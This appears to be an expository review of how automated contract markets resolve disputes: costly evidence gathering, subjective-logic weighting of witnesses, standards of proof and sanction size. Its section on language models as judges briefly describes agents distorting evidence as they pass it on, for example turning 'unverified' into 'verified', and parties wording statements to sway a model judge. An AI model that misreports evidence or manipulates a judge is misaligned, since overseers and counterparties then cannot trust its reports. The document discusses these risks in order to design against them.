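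In fact the frame rate was too low and the film was the wrong one. The consumer believes this, but the cheapest way to prove it is to check the frame rate and the second warning, which would cost 7 + 27 = 34. That is more than the penalty, so the consumer doesn't try to prove it. The supplier believes it kept the contract and opens the dispute to collect its 10.

| Turn | Agent | Move | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
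| 1 | Supplier | Claims that the frame rate was high enough and that the consumer owes it 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Consumer | Denies that the frame rate was high enough | 0 |
| 3 | Supplier | Checks the frame rate, which turns out to be too low | 7 |
| 4 | Consumer | Claims that the film was also wrong and that the supplier owes 30 | 0 |
| 5 | Supplier | Denies that the film was wrong | 0 |
| 6 | Consumer | Checks the second warning, which confirms the claim | 27 |
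| 7–8 | Both | Pass | 0 |

At turn 2 the consumer only wanted to avoid paying 10, and it did so with a free denial. The supplier then paid to establish the frame rate, which was half of the consumer's case. The consumer now needed only the check that cost 27, which was worth buying to win 30.

The consumer gains a net 3 (30 − 27), and the supplier loses 37 (30 + 7). These totals are calculated from the paper's figures. If the supplier had passed at turn 3, neither side would have gained or lost anything, and the breach would have gone unpunished.

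### Breaches that cost too much to prove

The film example illustrates a general rule that a self-interested victim won't pursue a claim if the cheapest sufficient evidence costs more than the penalty, however certain the victim is of the breach. Small changes in price can decide whether a claim is worth pursuing. In the earlier version of the example, the same two checks cost 5 and 20, so the consumer can prove everything for 25 and come out 5 ahead without the supplier's help.

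Oren and colleagues argue that the victim's choice is rational. They note that people also ignore minor breaches, partly to preserve a working relationship. They suggest that "pro-bono" third parties might bring cases that lose money but benefit the market as a whole.

The rule can let a dishonest provider escape penalties. Suppose it fails 20 customers, each of whom could claim 30 but would have to spend 34 to do so. No single claim is worth bringing, so the provider pays none of the 600 it owes. That total matters to the market because leaving it unpaid weakens the deterrent.

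One remedy is for customers to combine their claims. The pricing rule already allows a discount when an agent makes several checks at once, and a single log may cover many failures. If one month's log costs 34 and proves all 20 breaches, the customers could together pay 34 to recover 600. They would have to find one another, and the provider has no reason to help them.

Pooling can also help when only part of the evidence overlaps. Suppose three customers received the same bad film stream, under the same conditions as in the example. A single frame-rate check, costing 7, would serve all three, but each would still need its own check costing 27. Together they would pay 88 (7 + 3 × 27) and win 90. But if one customer paid for the frame-rate check alone, it would lose 4 while the other two gained 3 each. Each would therefore wait for another to start, unless they agreed to share the 7.

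Evidence from one case can also be reused in the next. Oren and colleagues note that if an earlier dispute has established the frame rate, a later one can start with it as a known fact. The first victim in effect pays for evidence that later claimants use, and a market could compensate it by charging them a share of the original cost.

All of this depends on probe results being public. If the supplier could have checked the frame rate privately, it could have hidden the bad result and lost only the 7, while the consumer would still have faced a bill of 34. Public results prevent this, but they also discourage a supplier from checking its own service, since it might be paying for evidence against itself.

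### Optimistic agents

The supplier made its costly check because the 2006 agents assume that every probe will give the result they want. To the supplier, spending 7 on the check seemed certain to bring a payment of 10. It also looked only one move ahead, so it didn't consider what the consumer could do with a bad result.

A more careful supplier would have asked how likely the frame rate was to be high enough. Call this probability *q*. If it expected to lose only the 7 in the bad case, the check would be worth making when

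$$3q - 7(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.7$$

If it expected the consumer to go on and win the penalty, the bad case would cost 37, and the condition would be

$$3q - 37(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.925$$

A supplier that was 80% sure of its frame rate would make the check if it looked one move ahead, but pass if it looked further. The optimistic supplier would make the check however unsure it was. The consumer also took a risk with its final check, paying 27 for a chance of 30, which was worthwhile only if it was more than 90% sure that the film was wrong.

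*Argumentation Based Contract Monitoring in Uncertain Domains* (2007), by the same researchers, Oren, Norman and Preece, drops the assumption of perfect luck, and in this version sensors can be wrong. Agents predict the result of a probe from their own opinion of the fact, expressed in subjective logic (a way of recording belief, disbelief and uncertainty). A more careful agent also considers what other sensors have already reported.

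The example is another dispute over a media package. The supplier incurs a sanction if it failed to send a text, or if the frame rate was below 25 and the film was not a horror film. An undelivered text is excused if the phone was full. The sanction is worth 200 to the consumer and -100 to the supplier.

| Paid for by | What it checks | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Whether the text arrived and whether the phone was full | 40 | The phone was probably full, so the claim about the text fails |
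| Consumer | Frame rate, with the better sensor | 50 | Probably too low, which supports the sanction |
| Supplier | Whether it was a horror film | 20 | Probably yes, which blocks the sanction |
| Consumer | Whether the film was *Cinderella* | 20 | Probably yes, so it was not a horror film |
| Supplier | Frame rate, with the cheaper sensor | 20 | Probably high enough, but not convincing enough to change the outcome |

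The consumer won 200 after spending 110, so it gained 90. The supplier lost 100 plus 40 in costs, for a total of 140. Together they spent 150 on evidence over a sanction that cost the supplier 100. Neither agent's forecast was reliable. The consumer wasted 40 because it believed that the phone had free memory, and the supplier's last check supported its case but did not prevent the sanction.

The consumer's opening move doesn't follow from the rule for choosing moves. It could have started with the cheaper frame-rate sensor. It believed with strength 0.9 that the frame rate was too low, and the environment rated that sensor's reliability at 0.6, so it should have expected a result of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. That is above the 0.5 threshold for accepting a statement, so by its own forecast the consumer could have won by spending 20 rather than 40. The example illustrates how a dispute can unfold,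 but it doesn't show what agents following the rule would do.

Better forecasts reduce wasted probes only to the extent that the agents' opinions are accurate. A confident but wrong agent behaves much like an optimistic one.

### Making the loser pay

A common way to deal with the cost of proof is to make the losing party pay the winner's costs. In the film example, the consumer could then spend 34 up front, win 30 and recover the 34. The supplier would pay 64 in all.

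The effect on an agent's decision depends on its chance of winning, *p*. Let *r* be the penalty, *c* the claimant's costs and *d* the defendant's costs, and suppose that each side buys its evidence before it knows the result. The claimant gains on average by bringing the case if

$$p > \frac{c}{r} \quad \text{when each side pays its own costs,}$$

$$p > \frac{c+d}{r+c+d} \quad \text{when the loser pays.}$$

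For the film claim, *r* is 30 and *c* is 34. When each side pays its own costs, the first fraction is above 1, so no chance of winning is high enough to make the claim worthwhile. If the loser pays and the defendant buys no evidence, the claimant needs only a 34/64 chance of winning, or about 53%.

The rule can have the opposite effect on a large claim. If the penalty is 200 and each side spends 34, a claimant that pays its own costs needs a 17% chance of winning to break even. If the loser pays, the claimant needs about 25%, because it also risks paying the other side's 34. The rule therefore encourages small claims with good evidence and discourages large ones with poor evidence.

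It also gives agents less reason to choose cheap evidence. Optimistic agents always expect to win, so they expect the other side to pay. They would have no reason to prefer checking the frame rate, which costs 7, to checking the first warning, which costs 10, or to stop once they had enough evidence. A market could limit this by refunding only the cost of the cheapest set of checks that would have proved the point.

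The loser-pays rule is hardest to justify when a claim fails for lack of proof. A lost the text-message dispute because nobody could establish the state of C's phone. Under the rule, A would also have had to pay for B to search B's own logs, even though B may well have broken the contract. The winner also can't get a refund if the loser has no money, so the market would need deposits from both sides.

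Oren and colleagues left loser-pays out of the 2006 mechanism and said that adding it would take further work. Their 2007 paper suggests that changing how each turn records costs would be enough. That may be enough for the accounting, but the agents must also choose probes before they know who will lose, so they need to estimate their chance of winning and how much the other side will spend.

### The cost of choosing a move

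An agent also has to decide what to say. Under both versions it considers every possible set of its arguments, combined with every set of facts it could check. With *n* arguments and *m* checkable facts, there are up to

$$2^{\,n} \times 2^{\,m} = 2^{\,n+m}$$

possible moves. Ten arguments and five facts give 32,768, which a computer can handle easily. Thirty arguments and ten facts give about 1.1 trillion. Each additional argument doubles the work.

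Working out the consequences of a single move is quick. In the 2007 version, the time grows in proportion to the number of links between statements and arguments. The difficulty is the number of moves to compare. Oren and colleagues expected that number to be manageable because a dispute usually involves only a few clauses. That is plausible for the film contract, which has four clauses, but a dispute over a supply chain may involve several contracts and many more facts.

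An agent can also settle for a good enough move by considering short moves first, with few arguments and probes, and using the best one it has found when its time runs out. Short moves also tend to be cheap. In *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence*, Oren, Norman and Preece (2007) likewise see an advantage in letting the parties stop arguing at any time, although the answer may then be wrong. But an agent with a faster computer could search further in the same time and find a complicated argument that its opponent missed, which would give it an advantage unrelated to whether it kept its contract.

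An agent that searches every move still considers only one turn. To foresee the loss of 37, the supplier in the film example would have needed to consider the consumer's reply, and to know what the consumer believed about the film and what its checks cost. Rival agents have good reason to hide such information, and under the 2006 strategy, an agent choosing between two moves of equal value picks the one that reveals less. In the example, the consumer didn't mention the wrong film until the supplier had already paid to check the frame rate.

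## Turning conflicting evidence into a verdict

When the parties stop arguing, the policing agent has logs, sensor readings and statements, some of which may contradict each other. It has to estimate from these how likely a breach is, and decide whether that probability is high enough for a finding of guilt.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose 2% of deliveries in a market breach the contract. A sensor raises an alarm for 90% of breaches, but also for 5% of proper deliveries. Among 1,000 deliveries, 20 are breaches, and the sensor catches 18. It also raises 49 false alarms among the other 980. So only 18 of the 67 alarms are genuine, or about 27%.

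This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with the base rate, meaning the share of breaches among all cases before anyone looks at the evidence:

$$P(\text{breach} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27$$

Each sensor raises an alarm after 90% of breaches and 5% of proper deliveries, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a breach by 18. The odds start at 2 to 98. Two alarms from independent sensors raise them to 648 to 98, a probability of about 87%. If one sensor raises an alarm and the other does not, the probability is about 4%.

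The second alarm adds this much evidence only if the sensors' errors are independent. If both sensors read the same faulty network line, they tend to raise false alarms together, so the second alarm adds little.

The right base rate also depends on how the case reached the policing agent. The 2% applies if the agent checks every delivery, but the CONOISE-G policing agent acts on complaints, and customers are more likely to complain when something has gone wrong. If half of all complaints are justified, a single alarm makes a breach about 95% likely. If complaining is free and only a tenth of complaints are justified, the probability is 67%.

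Bayes' rule needs a base rate and two error rates. A market can measure these for a sensor it uses thousands of times, but it will rarely have them for a witness who gives evidence once, about an unusual contract.

### The contract as a set of states

*Evidence-Based Electronic Contract Performance Monitoring* (Daskalopulu, Dimitrakos and Maibaum, 2002) describes a market in which a controller agent uses conflicting evidence to resolve disputes. The controller considers the agreement and each party's view of whether both sides have complied. It may also take into account recommendations from other agents.

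The method treats the contract as a finite state machine, a list of the situations the contract can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. As Oren and colleagues summarise it, a central monitor gives each agent a level of trust, combines the agents' reports and finds the most likely state.

Suppose a sales contract requires the seller to deliver by Friday and the buyer to pay within a week of delivery. The contract starts in the state "awaiting delivery". Delivery moves it to "payment due", and payment then moves it to "completed". If Friday passes without delivery, it moves to "seller in breach". If a week passes after delivery without payment, it moves to "buyer in breach".

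The states limit what the controller has to decide. If the parties agree that the goods arrived, only the payment is in question. But a mistake at one step carries over to the next. If the controller wrongly concludes that the seller delivered, a buyer who rightly refuses to pay will appear to be in breach.

In *e-Contract Representation for Defeasible Temporal Reasoning and Conflict Management*, Giannikis and Daskalopulu later used default logic to work out a contract's state from incomplete or inaccurate information. A default is an assumption that a program keeps until it learns otherwise, such as that goods sent by courier have arrived. This approach needs no numerical levels of trust, but ordinary default logic doesn't measure the strength of contrary evidence.

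### Opinions that include uncertainty

The 2002 method uses subjective logic, a system Audun Jøsang developed for reasoning from evidence of uneven quality. Its basic unit is an opinion about a statement, written (*b*, *d*, *u*), where *b* is belief, *d* is disbelief and *u* is uncertainty, and the three add up to one. An opinion of (0.5, 0.5, 0) means the evidence is evenly balanced, and (0, 0, 1) means there is no evidence, a difference that a single probability of 0.5 would not show.

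To turn an opinion into a probability, the policing agent divides the uncertainty according to a base rate *a*:

$$E = b + a \cdot u$$

The agent also needs to allow for how far it trusts a witness. If its trust in the witness is (*b*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *u*ₜ) and the witness's opinion is (*b*, *d*, *u*), discounting gives

$$(\,b_t b,\;\; b_t d,\;\; d_t + u_t + b_t u\,)$$

Distrust of the witness becomes uncertainty about the statement, so a known liar's testimony carries no weight, even as evidence for the opposite.

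The consensus operator then combines two independent opinions:

$$b = \frac{b_1 u_2 + b_2 u_1}{k}, \quad d = \frac{d_1 u_2 + d_2 u_1}{k}, \quad u = \frac{u_1 u_2}{k}, \quad k = u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2$$

Each opinion counts for more when the other is more uncertain. In the sale, suppose a well-trusted witness says the goods arrived and a less trusted one denies it.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
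|---|---|---|---|
| First witness's opinion | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trust in the first witness | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First opinion after discounting | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Second witness's opinion | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Trust in the second witness | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second opinion after discounting | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Combined opinion | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

With a base rate of 0.5, the probability that the goods arrived is about 0.71. If the buyer never paid and both deadlines have passed, the buyer is in breach with probability 0.71 and the seller with probability 0.29. A controller that picks the most likely state would blame the buyer. A controller that requires a probability of 0.8 would find neither party in breach, although one of them must have broken the contract.

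Unlike Bayes' rule, subjective logic applies the base rate only to the uncertain part of an opinion. Suppose a designer recorded the sensor's alarm as the opinion (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) that there was a breach, because the sensor catches 90% of breaches. With a base rate of 0.02, the probability of a breach would be 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.90, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.27. The designer has to allow for false alarms and the rarity of breaches when first forming the opinion, because the later steps will not correct it.

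The *u* in an opinion does not measure disagreement either. If one witness holds (0.9, 0, 0.1) and an equally trusted one holds (0, 0.9, 0.1), consensus gives about (0.47, 0.47, 0.05). The witnesses contradict each other, yet *u* has halved because there is more evidence. A policing agent that seeks further evidence only when *u* is high would stop here without establishing which witness was right.

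### A dispute over a web host

Milosevic, Jøsang and colleagues (2002), in *Discretionary Enforcement of Electronic Contracts*, worked through several disputes using these operators. In one, an internet provider hosts a merchant's website for $100 a month. The site may be down for two hours a month, and the merchant gets $10 off for every further two hours. More than a day of downtime is a breach.

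In one scenario the merchant complains of two days' downtime. The merchant's opinion that the server was down is (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the provider's is (0, 0.8, 0.2). A mediator trusts the merchant at (0.8, 0, 0.2) and the provider at only (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The combined opinion is about (0.66, 0.08, 0.26), which gives a probability of 0.79 that the server was down. The mediator requires 0.7, so it finds a breach.

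That finding depends on the difference in trust. If the mediator trusted the provider as much as it trusted the merchant, the same two statements would give a probability of about 0.57, and the complaint would fail.

In another scenario, an arbitrator combines the two parties' statements with its own evidence and an adviser's opinion, and gets 0.633, below the required 0.7. Milosevic and colleagues note that the arbitrator can either rule for the provider or look for more evidence. It consults the provider's external security auditor, which it trusts at (0.9, 0, 0.1). The auditor is almost certain that the server ran all month, which lowers the figure to 0.373, so the arbitrator clears the provider.

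One highly trusted witness can outweigh several others, so it is important to know why that witness deserves the trust. An external auditor may be independent, but one paid by the provider has a reason to keep the provider happy.

### Witnesses with something to gain

An agent that has always reported honestly may lie once its own interests are at stake, and the system will probably accept the lie because the agent's past honesty has earned it high trust. Oren and colleagues raised this problem in 2004.

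The merchant in the web-host dispute wants $1,000 in compensation. Milosevic and colleagues intended the trust levels to reflect each party's role in the transaction as well as its record, but the mediator still gives the merchant a belief of 0.8. A record of honest reports about small faults would be weak evidence that a claim of this size is honest, much like the clean delivery record of the provider that has never received a better offer.

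Oren and colleagues also warned about collusion. In the sale, with one weak witness denying that the goods arrived, the probability of delivery was 0.71. With five such witnesses, it would fall to about 0.46. With twelve, the probability that the goods did not arrive would exceed 0.7, enough to find the seller in breach under the standard in the web-host dispute. The consensus operator treats witnesses as independent, so a buyer that controls twelve easily created accounts can outweigh one good witness by repeating the same lie.

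Sabotage causes a different error. If a rival cuts the provider's network, every honest witness will report the outage, and the policing agent will correctly conclude that the website was down. It will then blame the provider unless it also checks what caused the outage. Oren and colleagues expected that failures beyond an agent's control would lead to the same mistake.

### Arguing about the evidence

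In their 2007 framework, Oren and colleagues kept subjective logic but added arguments about what the evidence means. Each argument follows a scheme, a reusable pattern with premises and a conclusion. Each scheme has one function that determines whether the argument applies and another that calculates how strongly it supports the conclusion. In the simplest scheme, "*A*, and *A* implies *B*, so *B*", both premises must have a belief of at least 0.5, and the conclusion takes the opinion of the weaker premise.

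In this framework, evidence comes from sensors, which can be devices or witnesses. Each sensor has a reliability for each fact it reports, and the policing agent discounts the report by that reliability, as in the 2002 method. If several arguments support or oppose the same conclusion, the agent normally combines them with the consensus operator. Oren and colleagues call this accrual.

A more specific argument can override the normal sum. In an example from Prakken, heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, but some people enjoy running in the rain on a hot day. An argument that takes both heat and rain as premises replaces the two separate ones. If somebody defeats the combined argument, the separate ones apply again.

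A market could use this feature against collusion, although Oren and colleagues do not work out such a scheme. Suppose two witnesses each say that the goods never arrived. A third argument could combine both statements with the premise that the same company owns both witnesses, and give the conclusion only the strength of one statement. It would override the two separate arguments and so prevent double counting.

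A scheme for testimony could handle conflicts of interest in a similar way, by applying only if the witness has nothing to gain. If the other party shows that the witness would receive part of the compensation, the testimony no longer counts, however honest the witness has been before. If "the website was down" and "the provider caused it" were separate premises, the provider could also admit an outage but argue that sabotage caused it.

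The framework therefore gives the parties a way to raise each of the 2004 objections, but does not settle them. Someone has to write the right schemes, and the wronged party has to discover and prove any conflict of interest. If nobody raises an objection, the framework adds up the reports weighted by reliability, much as the 2002 method did, so a hidden payment between two witnesses would not change the sum.

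The framework also cannot handle circular arguments. If two agents' logs support each other, neither gives the policing agent a starting point. Colluding agents could well offer such evidence. Oren and colleagues recognised this limitation and planned further work on it.

*Combining statistics and arguments to compute trust* applies a similar idea to trust ratings, combining an agent's past record with arguments drawn from its current and past contracts. In the experiments, this predicted behaviour better than the record alone, except when the agent doing the rating was highly cautious, when the two methods did equally well. The method rates how an agent will behave as a contract partner. Judging whether an agent is an honest witness is a related problem that the experiments do not directly test.

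### Complexity and evaluation of the 2007 framework

Both 2007 papers state that the time needed to evaluate a dispute grows in proportion to the number of links between statements and arguments. The one on contract monitoring calls this trivial to show, but neither gives a proof.

The claim is plausible for the simpler contract-monitoring version if the program processes each statement only after everything that affects it and keeps count of what remains. For the fuller framework, the claim needs more assumptions. Users can write their own functions for each scheme, and a slow function slows the whole calculation. The program must also check whether one argument overrides another, which can mean comparing many pairs. It represents a group of related statements by listing every combination of them, so ten statements give 1,024 combinations. Splitting statements into smaller groups reduces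 this number but does not remove the problem.

Neither paper reports an experiment. Each has one invented dispute, and the published figures contain errors that affect the outcome.

One dispute concerns whether a bridge needs concrete or steel. The first agent argues that the site is sandy, so the bridge needs concrete. It consults a sensor with reliability (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which reports (0.7, 0, 0.3). Discounting the report by the sensor's reliability should give a belief of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but the paper gives 0.56. The agent's opening argument requires a belief above 0.5, so it should have failed under the paper's rules.

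The other dispute is the media-package case, in which the supplier faced a sanction for a low frame rate. The consumer paid for the better frame-rate sensor, and the supplier later paid for the cheaper one. Here are the opinions that the frame rate was too low, calculated from the published readings:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensor, after discounting | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
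| Cheaper sensor, after discounting | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Combined | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The paper requires a belief above 0.5 for a sanction, so the supplier's last check should have prevented it. The published calculation gives 0.51 because it uses 0.64 for the better sensor's evidence instead of the correct 0.56, which the paper also prints. With the correct value, the consumer loses the 110 it spent on evidence instead of gaining 90, and the supplier loses 40 instead of 140.

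A special rule for sensors with no uncertainty also fails. If two such sensors report that a fact is true, each with the opinion (1, 0, 0), the rule adds their beliefs and gives a belief of 2 and an uncertainty of −1, but both values must lie between 0 and 1.

These mistakes do not show that the approach is unsound, because using the discounting and consensus formulas correctly would avoid the first two, and a better rule for evidence that is certain would remove the third. But the examples do not show that the framework reaches correct verdicts either. Testing that would require many disputes in which the experimenters know who broke the contract, including some with lying and colluding witnesses.

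### Standards of proof

The media-package case also shows that the verdict can depend on how the standard of proof treats uncertainty. The corrected opinion that the frame rate was too low has a belief of 0.43 and an uncertainty of 0.25. With a base rate of 0.5, this gives a probability of 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.55. That would support the sanction under a "more likely than not" standard, but not under the paper's standard, which requires a belief above 0.5.

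The two kinds of standard differ most when there is little evidence. Suppose a single weak witness leaves the policing agent with the opinion (0.4, 0, 0.6) that a provider broke its contract. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability of a breach is 0.7, although more than half of the opinion is uncertainty. If the base rate is instead 0.02, because only 2% of such providers are usually in breach, the same opinion gives 0.41. A base rate of 0.5 assumes that a provider is as likely to be guilty as innocent before anyone has given evidence, so it is not neutral.

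A standard should also reflect the harm that each kind of mistake causes. Let *w* be the harm from a wrongful verdict against an innocent agent, and *m* the harm from missing a breach. If the probability of a breach is *p*, a guilty verdict risks an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*w*, and a verdict of not guilty risks *pm*. The policing agent should find a breach when

$$p > \frac{w}{w+m}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 0.8 if a wrongful verdict is four times as harmful as a missed breach. A market could therefore accept a lower probability for a warning than for permanently excluding an agent. Both mistakes also affect how large a fine needs to be.

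The same sensors can produce very different numbers of mistakes, depending on how many alarms the policing agent requires. The table uses the earlier figures and assumes the agent checks all 1,000 deliveries, 20 of which are breaches.

| Evidence required for a verdict | Breaches found | Breaches missed | Wrongful verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from either of two sensors | 19.8 | 0.2 | 95.6 |
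| An alarm from the only sensor | 18.0 | 2.0 | 49.0 |
| Alarms from both of two sensors | 16.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Alarms from at least two of three sensors | 19.4 | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Alarms from all three sensors | 14.6 | 5.4 | 0.1 |

With three sensors, requiring all three alarms instead of two prevents about 7 wrongful verdicts but misses nearly 5 more breaches. That trade is worthwhile if a wrongful verdict does at least 0.7 times as much harm as a missed breach. More evidence can reduce both mistakes. Requiring two alarms out of three misses fewer breaches than relying on one sensor and produces far fewer wrongful verdicts. But the parties may not think the extra sensors are worth paying for.

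The 2007 framework also uses thresholds to assign the burden of proof. An ordinary premise holds only if belief in it is high enough, while a default premise holds as long as disbelief in it is low enough. If nobody knows anything about a fact, belief and disbelief are both zero and the opinion is (0, 0, 1), so an ordinary premise fails and a default premise holds.

In the lost-message dispute, making "the phone had free memory" an ordinary premise would put the burden of proof on A, while making it a default premise would put it on B. The media contract in the 2007 paper uses an ordinary premise, so the consumer has to prove that the phone had room. If the contract specified the type of premise, both parties would know who bears the burden before any dispute.

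### Language models as judges

Some disputes depend on how to interpret ordinary language, which sensors and state machines cannot do. A language model can at least read the agreement, and the 2026 experiment on self-negotiated contracts uses one to decide whether a deal covers a proposed move. Other recent designs limit what a model, or the agent being examined, can contribute to the verdict.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) uses a separate, deterministic program to check whether an agent has completed a task. A typical task is to copy a file to another site and confirm that it arrived. The checker reads the state of the service directly and does not admit the agent's own report as evidence. It then chooses what to do next:

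| What the evidence shows | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent fell short | Run the agent again with the correct target |
| The service fell short | Wait and check again |
| Both fell short | Run the agent again, then wait |
| Not enough evidence | Escalate the case and check once more |

This method ignores the interested witness's testimony. It works for a file because the checker can see whether the file is there. It would not have helped with C's phone, since nobody had recorded the state of the phone's memory.

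The evaluation reports separately how often there was enough evidence to decide a case and how often the checker then identified the right cause. Both figures matter because a checker that decides only 60 of 100 cases and gets 57 right is correct in 95% of the cases it decides, but leaves 40 disputes open.

*AgentEval* (2026) likewise separates what an agent did from whether the surviving evidence can establish it. If a log disappears, the policing agent may no longer be able to prove what the other agent did. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) classifies each duty as fulfilled, violated or unresolved. A contract dispute that ends as unresolved still needs a burden-of-proof rule to determine whether anyone pays.

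*Beyond Corrected Memory* also lists ways agents can distort evidence as they pass it on, such as changing "unverified" to "verified" or applying evidence about one supplier to all suppliers. If one language model summarised the lost-message dispute for another, it could turn "B says the phone was full" into "the phone was full". A judge working from the summary would treat B's defence as fact. To prevent this, the policing agent should keep the original statements and record who made each one.

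A model's own confidence is also a poor substitute for an opinion with measured reliability. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) warns that language-model agents' self-reported probabilities are often unreasonable to trust. In its design, the agents supply possible answers, arguments and evidence, while a separate program keeps and updates the official probabilities, so an agent cannot declare itself certain. But the program may take its starting scores from a language model, in which case the result is accurate only if those scores are.

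These designs specify how to handle evidence, but they do not establish how accurately a language model would judge a contract dispute. A useful test would give the model disputes with known answers and count wrongful findings of breach separately from missed breaches, because overall accuracy could be very misleading. If 2% of deliveries are breaches, a model that always answers "no breach" is right 98% of the time but misses every breach. The test should also include parties that write their statements to influence the model, because an agent with money at stake has a strong incentive to learn what persuades the judge.

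Asking a second model may not help much if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model has the error rates of the sensor at the start, so that 27% of its guilty verdicts are correct. The second model agrees with 90% of the correct guilty verdicts but also repeats 90% of the wrongful ones. When both find a breach, the chance that one occurred is still 27%. If their errors were independent, it would be 87%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that agents on the same model usually failed on the same missions, so shared mistakes are a realistic concern and a reason to use different models or, better still, different kinds of evidence.

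## How large a sanction must be

A fine equal to what a provider gains by breaking its contract is too small to deter the breach, because the provider may never face a complaint, and a complaint may fail for lack of evidence. Wrongful verdicts raise the necessary fine further, since providers that comply sometimes pay it too.

### The deterrence condition

In the earlier example, a provider gains 20 by dropping customer A for a better offer from B. Call this gain *g*. Let *p* be the chance that a breach leads to a sanction, *q* the chance that a provider suffers a sanction despite keeping its contract, and *s* the size of the sanction. Compared with a market that has no sanctions, breaking the contract brings the provider *g* − *ps* on average, and keeping it costs *qs*. Keeping it pays at least as well if *g* − *ps* ≤ −*qs*, which gives

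$$g \le (p-q)\,s$$

A breach leads to a sanction only if the customer complains, the evidence is sufficient and the policing agent finds the provider guilty. Suppose customers complain about 80% of breaches, 70% of those complaints produce enough evidence, and 90% of those cases end in a guilty verdict. Then

$$p = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.5$$

The table shows the smallest sanction that would keep the provider from taking the 20.

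| | No wrongful verdicts (*q* = 0) | *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| *p* = 0.2 | 100.0 | 133.3 |

The same error rate raises the required fine by a larger proportion when fewer breaches lead to a sanction. It adds a ninth to the fine at *p* = 0.5 and a third at *p* = 0.2. At *p* = 0.05 no fine would deter breaches, because a provider would be equally likely to pay it whether it complied or not.

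The provider can also lower *p* by dropping the customer least likely to complain, or one whose evidence would cost more to gather than the claim is worth. A fine based on the market's average *p* would be too small to deter those breaches.

Wrongful verdicts and missed breaches weaken deterrence equally in this formula, since raising *q* by 0.05 has the same effect as lowering *p* by 0.05. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this as a result of the standard economic theory of law enforcement. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) note that Lando questioned it and that others criticised Lando's argument. The effect on deterrence also depends on the kind of mistake. If a shared network sometimes fails and the policing agent blames whichever provider was using it, honest and dishonest providers face the same risk. This raises both *p* and *q*, so the gap between them changes little.

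### Severe fines and rare investigations

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave this kind of reasoning its modern economic form. His offenders break the law when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and resources on something else. If *Y* is the income from an offence, *f* is the punishment in money terms and *U* is the value the offender places on an amount of money, the expected value of the offence is

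$$p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

For an offender that cares only about its average income, this comes to *Y* − *pf*, which matches the deterrence condition without wrongful verdicts.

Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker showed that if offenders respond only to the expected fine *pf*, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those caught enormous amounts.

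A policing agent could do something similar by investigating one complaint in ten, chosen at random. With the earlier figures, *p* would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and *q* from 0.05 to 0.005, and the fine needed would rise from 44.4 to 444. An honest provider would still lose 2.2 to wrongful fines on average, and the market would save nine-tenths of its investigation costs. But the honest provider would have a 1 in 200 chance of losing 444, which might ruin it, and nine out of ten complainants would not have their complaints investigated.

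Attitudes to risk also matter. According to Becker, raising *p* by a given percentage deters risk-seeking offenders more than raising *f* by the same percentage, and deters risk-averse offenders less. Judges commonly say that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, which in his model implies that offenders are risk-seeking. The owner of a software agent can program either attitude, so a market designer cannot assume one. In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

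### What an agent can pay and will accept

A fine of 444 has no more effect than a fine of 60 on an agent that can lose only 60. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), this limit is the offender's wealth, and if that is less than the harm, even taking all of it will not deter enough. In a market of software agents, the limit may be much lower than the owner's wealth, because the policing agent can usually take only the offending agent's deposit, *D*.

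Honest agents impose a second limit. If a contract would bring a provider a profit of *π* before any wrongful fines, it will sign only if *qs* is no more than *π*. A workable fine must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{g}{p-q} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min\!\left(D,\; \frac{\pi}{q}\right)$$

Here are some cases with *g* = 20 and *q* = 0.05:

| *p* | Deposit | Profit | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine possible | Result |
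|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 5 | 44.4 | 60 | Any fine from 44.4 to 60 works |
| 0.5 | 40 | 5 | 44.4 | 40 | The deposit is too small |
| 0.2 | 150 | 5 | 133.3 | 100 | An honest provider will not sign |
| 0.2 | 150 | 10 | 133.3 | 150 | Any fine from 133.3 to 150 works |

In the third case, a larger deposit would not help, because a fine of 133.3 costs an honest provider 6.7 on average and the contract earns it only 5. If tying up the money for the length of the contract costs 1%, a deposit of 133.3 costs the provider another 1.3, so it needs a profit of at least 8.

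Lopes Cardoso designed an adaptive sanction to address the same conflict. The aim is a fine large enough to make agents comply but not so large that it deters too many of them from signing contracts.

The parties can also change the contract. If A agrees from the start to pay 65 instead of 60, B's offer of 80 is worth only 15 more to the provider, and the provider's profit under the contract rises from 5 to 10. At *p* = 0.2, the necessary fine falls to 100 and the largest fine the provider would accept rises to 200. A pays 5 more, but the provider will now accept a deposit large enough to deter it from leaving. Splitting a large job into several small ones, with payment after each, can also reduce what the provider gains by leaving.

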